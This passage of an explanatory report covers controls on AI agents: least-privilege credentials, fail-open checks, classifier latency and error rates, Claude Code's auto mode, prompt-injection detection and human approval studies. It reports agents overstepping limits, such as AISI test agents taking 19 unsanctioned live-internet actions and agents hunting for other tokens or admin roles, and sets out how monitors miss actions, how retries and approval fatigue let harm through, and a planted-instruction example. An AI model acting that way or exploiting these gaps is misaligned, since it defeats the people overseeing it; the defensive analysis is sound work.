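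Even perfect enforcement of this rule would leave a large gap, because the rule allows customer data in approved tools. *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a survey of 400 security decision-makers at British and American companies, commissioned by the security vendor BlackFog. Among organisations that had had a data incident, 77% said that an approved AI tool was involved. BlackFog sells data protection, so it has an interest in this result, and the figure may be high partly because more people use approved tools. Still, blocking unapproved tools does not prevent incidents that involve only approved ones.

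### When an agent can do more than anyone meant it to

Agents can have more access than their task requires, just as a download button can allow too much. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a serious case of this in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network. The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

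The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download software. They therefore didn't need to break out of their sandbox, the sealed environment that separated them from the institute's other systems. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, because the institute did not think models with alignment training needed that instruction. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes this as a gap between capability and authority. The agents' connections let them do far more than the institute intended.

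The actions began on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring raised an alert on the 28th. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, which it attributes partly to vigilant people outside the institute. The figure of 10 in 122 is a poor estimate of how often a company's own agents would misbehave, because the institute had switched off safety filters that ordinary customers' models have, and a mistake in some runs made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The case still shows that a sandbox offers little protection against an action it has been set up to allow.

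AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding finer controls on network traffic. Several of the actions took place on GitHub, where programmers both publish and download code. A list of approved websites might well have included GitHub, so the controls would also have to distinguish downloading from posting.

### Limits that hold when a check is wrong

Every check is sometimes wrong, and Microsoft (2026) points out that an attacker who influences an agent's plan may get harmful results without the agent exceeding its permissions. Narrowing those permissions reduces what the agent can do even when every check has failed. If an agent's login doesn't allow it to delete production data, the database blocks the deletion even if a classifier rated it safe.

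The first step is agent identity, which means giving each agent its own login instead of letting it use an employee's or share a general account with other software. A company can then give the agent fewer rights than the employee who uses it, and the logs will show which of the two acted. Bhushan adds that the log should connect each action to the person who delegated the task, because a login alone identifies the agent but doesn't show why it is allowed to act.

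The principle of least privilege is that a login should have only the rights its work requires. If PocketOS's token had given the right only to manage web domains, Railway would have refused the deletion. Least privilege is an old idea in security, but companies still neglect it. TechTarget reports that Verizon traced many breaches involving outside suppliers to weak login security or to users and software accounts with more rights than they needed.

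Short-lived credentials are tokens or passwords that stop working after a set time, perhaps 15 minutes. The PocketOS agent could not have used an expired token. Sophos (2026) recommends replacing long-lived credentials with short-lived ones for all software accounts. Bhushan would go further by keeping reusable credentials away from the model altogether. A gateway would hold them and attach a short-lived credential to a request only after the policy check had approved it. An agent that starts a second agent should give it no more rights than its own.

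These limits have weaknesses. A token that expires after 15 minutes still leaves time for a deletion that takes nine seconds. Some agents, such as one that clears out old storage volumes, need dangerous rights to do their jobs. And because nobody knows in advance exactly what an agent will need, companies are constantly tempted to grant it broad rights to avoid interruptions. Permissions can rule out whole kinds of action, but the company still depends on its checks for the actions an agent is allowed to take.

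### When the check itself is unavailable

A check can crash, lose its network connection or take too long to respond. The enforcement point must then allow the action or block it, which engineers call failing open and failing closed. If nobody has chosen, the software's default applies. In Copilot Studio, if the outside service that does the check doesn't respond within one second, the agent runs the tool anyway, unless an administrator has chosen to block it.

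Suppose a check is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and a company has ten agents working around the clock, each taking a step every 3.75 seconds as in the earlier example. If the check fails open, about 6,900 steps go ahead unchecked each month. Nearly all of them will probably be harmless, but they may not be a random sample, because an attacker who can overload the check can choose when it is off.

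If the check fails closed, the ten agents lose about seven hours of work between them, and some may stop partway through a task. An agent that has cancelled a customer's flight and cannot book the replacement leaves the customer worse off than if it had never started. Frequent stoppages also give staff a reason to switch the check off or work around it.

The sensible choice depends on the action. Reading a public web page can go ahead without a check, but deleting production data, publishing a file or sending customer data to a new destination should wait for one. Copilot Studio's documentation describes one setting for a whole environment (a group of agents and their data), not a setting for each action. A company using it could put agents that can delete or publish in an environment that fails closed, and leave the rest on the default.

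Partial failures are easier to overlook. Microsoft notes that if an administrator hasn't connected one component, Defender keeps blocking agents' suspicious actions but shows no alerts about them in its portal. Anthropic designed the government version of its account restrictions so that Claude rejects a request if the customer's network sends a garbled list of approved accounts. This makes the misconfiguration obvious instead of silently letting everyone in.

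A check can also fail by being too slow. Under Copilot Studio's default setting, a check that takes two seconds to recognise a dangerous action gives no more protection than one that has crashed.

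## Checking each action quickly and accurately enough

Any check that runs before an action makes the agent wait. In *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, the time for one step is a sum:

time per step = model's time + tool's time + time for the checks

The model usually accounts for most of the time each step takes. Chen and colleagues timed an agent running GPT-5.5 at 3.75 seconds per step, the pace assumed in the earlier examples. Adding a check of a few milliseconds to each step makes no noticeable difference to such an agent, but a three-second check nearly doubles the length of the job.

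### What each kind of check costs

Deterministic rules are by far the fastest way to check an action. Aravind's AgentWall took 0.2 milliseconds on average to reach a decision, and FORGE also took less than a millisecond. In tests of the policy engine described in *Sapien* (2026), the rules took less than 1 millisecond per step, but intercepting and logging each call took 15 to 45 milliseconds, which is still only about 1% of a 3.75-second step.

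Checks that use a language model are hundreds or thousands of times slower than a rule. Chen and colleagues timed two small models. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that answers only "safe" or "unsafe", took 0.15 seconds per step. Their own model, Safety Sentry, took longer, at 1.57 seconds, because it reasons about the action and writes an explanation. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed a general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as it judged coding agents' commands. Its median time was 3.2 seconds, and one decision in twenty took more than 6.4 seconds.

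| Check | Time per action | Share of a 3.75-second step | Added to 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic rule (AgentWall) | 0.0002 s | 0.005% | 0.02 s |
| Classifier with a one-word answer (Llama Guard 3) | 0.15 s | 4% | 15 s |
| Small model that explains its answer (Safety Sentry) | 1.57 s | 42% | 2 min 37 s |
| General-purpose model that explains its answer (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 3.2 s | 85% | About 5 min |

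Without checks, the 100 steps would take 6 minutes 15 seconds. The measurements come from different machines and tasks, so only the large differences are meaningful. The last two checks would usually exceed Copilot Studio's default limit of one second and finish too late to stop an action.

A faster model can judge agents' actions more accurately than a slower one. Chen and colleagues asked models to sort actions into those to run, those to ask a person about and those to refuse. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the right category 72.7% of the time, compared with 91.0% for Safety Sentry, a far smaller model that they had trained for this job. Safety Sentry's lead was smaller on an email service that wasn't included in its training (85.4% against 80.8%), so part of its advantage came from familiarity with the systems involved.

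*SARC* treats any check that calls another language model as "structurally suspect", because the call can double the time per step and the second model is as unpredictable as the one it is supposed to restrain. It recommends turning the model's judgment into a rule or a simple classifier beforehand. This works for recurring decisions but less well for context-dependent words like "necessary". A company can still use a model for those cases and stay within its time budget if few actions need the model.

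### Sending only the hard cases to a model

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) uses a layered check to catch prompt injection. The check examines only tool calls that change something, such as sending an email or making a payment, and lets the agent read freely.

The first layer is a conventional statistical classifier, not a language model. It estimates the probability that an action is malicious from the order of the agent's calls and the source of each value in the current call, which could be the user's request, a trusted record or outside material such as an email. The system allows the action if the estimate is below 0.33, blocks it at 0.66 or above, and otherwise passes it to the second layer. That layer allows the action if its values come from trusted sources and appear on a list of recipients, account numbers and similar values from earlier legitimate runs. Any action still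 undecided goes to the judge, a language model that compares the action with the user's request.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file called `bills.txt`, which contains a new account number. The first layer can't decide, because the number came from an outside file. The second layer has no record of it. The judge can allow the payment because the user asked the agent to take the details from that file. If someone has added "use this account instead" at the end of the file, the judge should treat that sentence as a planted instruction and block the payment. The judge would probably allow payment on a forged invoice that has the attacker's number in the usual place.

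The judge takes 1.2 seconds per call, and an average task in the team's tests contained two actions for it to consider. The saving is easy to work out:

- Judging every action: 2 × 1.2 seconds = 2.4 seconds per task
- Judging 3.1% of actions: 2.4 seconds × 0.031 = about 0.07 seconds per task

The first two layers add less than 0.01 seconds on average, but an action that reaches the judge still waits the full 1.2 seconds.

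The saving barely affected accuracy. On recordings of seven kinds of agent, the layered system allowed 96.4% of harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. The judge alone allowed 98.0% and blocked 95.4%, but with a less carefully written prompt those figures fell to 82.0% and 75.5%.

But the 3.1% depends on the agents doing familiar work. When Sequeira and Iqbal replaced the statistical classifier with hand-written rules, 31% of decisions reached the judge, which by the same arithmetic raises the average to about 0.74 seconds per task. On tasks from outside its training data, the original system allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs. A company that gives its agents a new kind of work can expect more false alarms until it retrains the classifier. The first layer also settles 96% of actions without the judge, so the judge can't correct mistakes that the first layer makes confidently.

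Cruder ways to save time include skipping the check for low-stakes calls, reusing old decisions and checking calls in batches, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that attackers can exploit all of them. For example, a saved decision to let an agent upload code to a repository becomes dangerous if someone later makes the repository public. Attackers could also overwhelm layered checks by provoking more borderline calls than the slow layer can handle.

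### Claude Code's auto mode, step by step

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It originally showed users a permission prompt, a request to approve or refuse one action, before it ran most commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a layered check that replaces most of these prompts. Auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, which makes it one of the best-documented systems of this kind in wide use. An action goes through these steps:

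1. Claude Code compares the action with a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and with the user's own "always allow" rules. Actions that match run at once. Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to let arbitrary programs run, such as blanket permission for Python scripts, because the most damaging commands could use it to skip the later steps.
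2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, on the reasoning that developers can review them afterwards in their version history.
3. Everything else goes to a fast filter. This covers shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project. A language model answers yes or no in a single token, the smallest unit of text it produces, with instructions to block if in doubt.
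4. If the filter flags the action, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Only the closing instruction differs between the two passes, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the first.
5. If the decision is to block, the agent receives the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block.
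6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and turns to the user. If it is running as a background job with nobody to ask, it shuts down.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code's auto mode denies an action if the company's server has taken on the review of the session but returns no verdict for that action.

Anthropic's examples of behaviour to block include an agent that hits a login error and then searches files for other access tokens. The PocketOS deletion began this way, although that agent ran in a different product.

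The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's own explanations, because the agent might argue persuasively but wrongly that the user had already approved the action. It also does not receive the results of earlier tool calls, where planted instructions would appear. A separate scanner examines those results and adds a warning for the agent if they look like an attempt to hijack it.

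Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's text and the tool results made it worse at catching overreach, perhaps because a longer transcript gives the agent's own account more influence. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Withholding tool results from the classifier makes some actions harder to check. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked that number up or made it up.

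### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Two error rates describe a check like this. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks or flags, and the false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. Anthropic's results from March 2026 give both rates for the fast filter alone and for the two stages together:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
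|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent overreaching | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed nearly all the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. It considers only actions that the fast filter has flagged, so it can't catch a dangerous action that the filter let through. When it releases a flagged action, it either corrects a false alarm or allows a dangerous action. Adding the second stage can therefore never lower the false negative rate.

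In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. One user had told the agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). The agent and the classifier both treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version did more harm than good.

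The 17% figure is also imprecise. It represents about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The set is small because it includes only cases where an agent attempted something dangerous in real work and someone noticed.

### Why most blocks are wrong

Even with a false positive rate of 0.4%, the share of blocks that are justified depends on the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are dangerous.

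Suppose that agents take 10,000 actions, about ten and a half hours of work for one agent at 3.75 seconds per step, and that 10 of the actions are dangerous. The 10 is an assumption. With Anthropic's March error rates, the results would be:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,990 | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions blocked, out of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
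| Dangerous actions missed, out of 10 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 1 in 92 | 1 in 6 |

With both stages, the check wrongly blocks about 40 harmless actions, catches 8 dangerous ones and misses 2. Only about one block in six is correct, even though the check is wrong about just one harmless action in 250. Harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so even this low error rate produces more false blocks than there are dangerous actions.

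In the table, the second stage avoids about 810 false blocks but lets through one more dangerous action. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the action deletes a branch of code that someone can restore, but not if it deletes a production database.

The share of blocks that are correct depends on how common dangerous actions are. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, about two in three blocks would be correct. If only one were, about one in 49 would be. To judge how far to trust an alert, a security team therefore needs an estimate of how often its own agents attempt something dangerous, as well as the vendor's error rates.

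### Why a false block can be cheap

A false-block rate of 0.4%, or 40 in 10,000 actions, would be a serious problem if each false block ended the agent's task. If errors are independent, a task with 500 checked actions has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰) of at least one false block, so most tasks of that length or longer would not finish.

Auto mode avoids this by telling the agent why it blocked an action and letting the agent continue. According to Anthropic, a false block then results in a single retry, and the agent usually finds another way. The tests of FORGE and ActPlane described earlier also showed agents recovering from a refusal when they received an explanation.

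OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Instead, a separate model reviewed them and denied seven. The agent then continued by a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

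The reviewing model caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach, but it never examines what happens inside the sandbox. This design therefore relies on a narrow sandbox, much as auto mode relies on project files being easy to restore.

A false block is disruptive when the agent has no other way to complete the task. If a customer asks a company to erase their account and the agent has only one tool for doing so, blocking that tool means a person has to step in.

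Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get through. If an agent kept rephrasing the same bad command and each version had an independent 17% chance of passing, there would be a 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%, chance that at least one of the first three passed. Real attempts would resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower. The added risk is still a good reason to stop an agent after three blocks in a row instead of letting it try indefinitely.

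### Later tests of auto mode

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports on several months of further testing, including a comparison with human reviewers and a prompt-injection trial, which later sections cover. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into recordings of real coding work. Apollo shared its successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

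The false negative rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, so the improvement went beyond memorising Apollo's examples. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the rate to expect in ordinary use, because these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

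Most of the improvement came from giving the classifier more facts. It can now check whether a code repository is public or private before the agent sends anything there, and whether a command would destroy unsaved work. These facts partly make up for the tool results withheld from the classifier, without exposing it to the agent's own arguments. Anthropic also added a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks. Mistaken evidence of the user's consent should therefore no longer lead it to approve those actions.

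Anthropic describes three incidents that auto mode prevented among its own staff:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to put the same report on a public code-sharing site. The imaginary company's publishing rule forbids exactly this.
- An agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (small units of running software) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of specialised processors.
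- An agent that needed read-only access to billing records reached for a role with full administrative control.

These cases show that the dangers are real and that the classifier can catch them, but not how often it does, because Anthropic chose the examples and doesn't report how many the classifier missed over the same period. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

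*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. It found a far higher false negative rate, partly because many of the changes were file edits that never reached the classifier.

### Why the miss rates differ

These false negative rates come from different sets of dangerous actions. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so they probably leave out overreach that nobody noticed. Apollo's attacks were designed to be harmful, and many such actions would break a rule whatever the user had asked for.

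Ambiguous requests are harder to check. If a user asks an agent to cancel "my stale job" and a colleague's job has almost the same name, the right command and the wrong one look alike. To tell them apart, the classifier needs to know who owns each job, but that information is usually in the tool results, which it doesn't receive. Anthropic's analysis of the classifier's misses points to the same difficulty, since it tended to recognise that an action was dangerous but misjudge whether the user had authorised it.

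The tests also calculate the rate differently. One method counts only the actions that the classifier judged, which measures the classifier. Another counts every dangerous change, including edits that skip the classifier by design. The second figure matters more to a company, because an unchecked edit can do as much damage as a misjudged one. Letting project edits through unchecked is reasonable when the project contains only source code, but riskier when the same folder holds the settings of a live system or a list of jobs for deletion.

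Each of these rates will therefore differ at another company. A team that names the exact job, branch or record it means should see fewer misses than one that asks an agent to "tidy things up".

### Judging what a command does instead of how it looks

All the checks so far can miss harm hidden in another file, as can the tool-call checks in the ActPlane tests. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, a common command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so the same command that removes only temporary files in one project could erase the source code and its history in another.

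A system called Caper first runs each command in a sealed copy of the agent's workspace with no network connection. It then gives a model a short report of what happened, including which files changed and whether the command read any passwords or tried to contact an outside address. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

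Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool, and the tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| Check | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Auto mode, with GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier | 62.7% | 3.9% |
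| Caper's model without the report of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model with the report | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the model could avoid harm only by blocking most harmless commands. When it had the report, it allowed fewer harmful commands and blocked fewer harmless ones. Making a classifier stricter or more lenient reduces one of these errors but increases the other, whereas better evidence can reduce both.

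The tasks favour Caper because the team designed them around hidden harm. The test of auto mode also used a different classifier model from the one in Anthropic's product, so the result doesn't describe the product as sold. On a broader set of 682 coding tasks, the gap was smaller. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no check, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper.

The report didn't slow the model's decision, which took a median of 3.2 seconds with it and 3.3 seconds without it. The trial run added about half a second to each approved command. These times make Caper too slow to check every action, but plausible as the last layer, for commands that faster checks can't settle.

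During a trial run, malicious code could detect the sealed copy and do nothing harmful until it reaches the real system. Like ActPlane, Caper also can't detect what a request would change inside a remote service. For the PocketOS deletion, its report would show only an attempt to contact the cloud provider.

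## How well people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them

Auto mode's classifier misses some dangerous actions, but it is best judged against the person whose approval it replaces. In August 2026, Anthropic published a large experiment that measured how well people catch dangerous actions at permission prompts.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

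The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. With this many testers, the human figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. Subtraction gives the rest:

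| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Suppose a company used the classifier and also had a person like these testers approve every action, so that either could stop it. Together they would stop 943 of the 1,053 commands. The person would have to read every prompt, but the catch rate would rise only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

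The testers also did worse on the commands that the classifier missed, which is where the company would most need them. They caught only 5% of those, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked.

The number of dangerous commands stopped depends on who makes the final decision. If the classifier had only flagged commands and the testers had decided whether to block them, only the 137 commands that both caught, or 13%, would have been stopped. People would probably look harder at a flagged command than at a routine prompt, but the experiment didn't test that.

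Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, part of the drop could be because people who click quickly get through more prompts and so made up more of those tested late.

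### How far the result applies to real work

The testers weren't working on their own projects and could reasonably assume that a test environment held nothing valuable, so an engineer looking at a command that would delete their own company's database would probably take more care. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a rough guide at best to what a company's own staff would catch.

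Anthropic sells the automated option, and the choice of commands may have favoured it. Clearly dangerous commands suit a classifier that recognises danger well but often misjudges what the user has authorised. Real users know what they asked for, so they can spot a deletion they didn't want even if it looks ordinary. The testers had little chance to use that kind of knowledge. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the result covers only one of the two error rates.

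Even so, these objections don't easily explain such a wide gap. If real users caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch only 54%.

Another of Anthropic's figures, that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, is much weaker evidence. Anthropic takes it as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one prompt in a hundred were dangerous. Light review can also be deliberate. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described doing much the same, though several also said they skip an agent's explanations because there is too much to read.

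Many Claude Code users let some or all actions run without an approval prompt, so they have no chance to reject those actions if they are dangerous. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off altogether.

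*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command, such as `python3 setup.py`, but not what it would do to the files. The reports only cover cases where damage occurred, so they can't show how often a prompt prevented it.

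### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged and whose account holders had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a reversible change to a local file, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company.

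Harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These figures are hard to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. For example, the two modes would be equally safe if each had serious harm in five of 1,000 sessions. But if the monitoring flagged 79 manual sessions and 208 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode would look safer only because more of its harmless sessions were flagged. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind the monitoring flagged.

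Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. A "manual" session may include commands that no person saw because a standing rule had approved them. Auto mode lets agents work for longer, which gives each session more opportunity for harm and may bias the comparison in the opposite direction. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but is not controlled enough to confirm it.

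### Two studies in which people caught more

People did considerably better in two smaller studies from outside Anthropic. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of those the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

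Some of the misses may have reflected personal preference. Of these 34 participants, 30 approved an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. When the agent asked about actions beyond the task, they approved two-thirds of them. Overall, this group blocked only 39.6% of such actions.

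*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that seem harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. An ordinary approval prompt shows an approved recipient and an unremarkable file name.

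Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when shown an ordinary prompt, and 24.2% when shown a screen that quoted the user's original restriction and stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from having more information, since they approved 32.5% when shown a plain log of the same facts in time order. The difference between the log and the screen could be due to chance.

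With the better screen, the median decision took 33.2 seconds instead of 16.3, and participants approved 85.8% of legitimate requests instead of 91.7%. The summaries participants saw were always correct, but the software that would write them in practice missed about one violation in ten.

| Study | Unsafe requests | Share people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | One per session | 13.6% |
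| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompts | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences shown | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

People caught far more bad requests when these were common. The tasks differ too much to prove that frequency explains the gap, but it is a plausible explanation, because someone who sees a bad request every minute has a reason to keep looking. Dangerous requests are rare in most companies, so Anthropic's experiment is more realistic in this respect.

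### Why people approve dangerous actions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A person answering an agent's permission prompts similarly sees a long run of sensible requests before a bad one.

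Approval fatigue adds to this, because people who see one harmless prompt after another learn that "yes" is nearly always the right answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to induce it. An attacker who controls what an agent reads might provoke dozens of harmless requests before a dangerous one. If the testers' drop from 17% to 5% is typical, this tactic would cut the chance of detection by more than two-thirds.

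The person approving an agent's actions is often also the user who wants the job done, a double role that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Refusing an action delays the user's own work, so the user has a reason to approve a request before reading it. Anthropic's testers were in a similar position because they had a coding task to finish.

An older explanation comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, operators lose more skill and awareness of the situation as an automated system becomes more capable, so they are least prepared to intervene when it matters most. For example, a developer who no longer writes database commands gets less practice at recognising a bad one.

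### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues take Bainbridge's point further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Judging an agent's actions requires attention, knowledge of the task and a habit of questioning. Prolonged use of AI weakens all three, because the agent now does the work that used to exercise them. Weaker reviewing can then make the agents worse. If a developer trains its models to treat users' approvals as a sign of good work, tired reviewers will reward agents for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

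The short-term part of this argument has good support, but the claim of lasting decline is less certain. Much of the evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a language model, or from developers' own accounts of feeling distant from code they review. The drop among Anthropic's testers happened within a single session, so a break might have reversed it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it is running. Those who do adapt may do so by giving up on review, as the users who switched off Claude Code's prompts seem to have done. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better tools help but can't cure the fatigue of a long session. They reject the idea that better-aligned models will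 make oversight unnecessary, since that relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

The paper groups its remedies into six kinds:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation |
| Better-chosen decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents it for review as a whole |
| Monitoring of reviewers | A manager checks whether review times shrink while approval rates stay the same |
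| Training | Staff regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload | Reviewers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The person who approves an action doesn't benefit from its approval |

Breaks, rotation and separate roles don't depend on a tired reviewer noticing the problem. Monitoring reviewers is more troublesome. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance.

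### Experts who caught the AI's mistakes

Experts often review AI well when they have time and can see the underlying evidence. In O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 real patients. For each patient, one cardiologist worked with an AI system and another worked without it. Specialists who didn't know which assessments were AI-assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. The cardiologists reported that the AI invented facts in eight cases, including a heart abnormality that appeared in none of the reports, but they may have missed others. The AI often corrected itself when they challenged it.

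*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined radiologists who gave the second opinion on a scan. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI rather than a colleague, so they plainly weren't deferring to the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%, against 85.0% with a human) because the AI raised more false alarms.

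Experience helps people resist AI errors, but more in some studies than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study with nine readers, false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as clear from 63% to 23%, but didn't change the share for very experienced readers. In the mammogram study, however, the most experienced radiologists lost nearly half their accuracy when the AI was wrong.

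These doctors were all making judgments they had trained for, with the scan or test results in front of them. A developer interrupted by a one-line approval prompt has much less information to judge by.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

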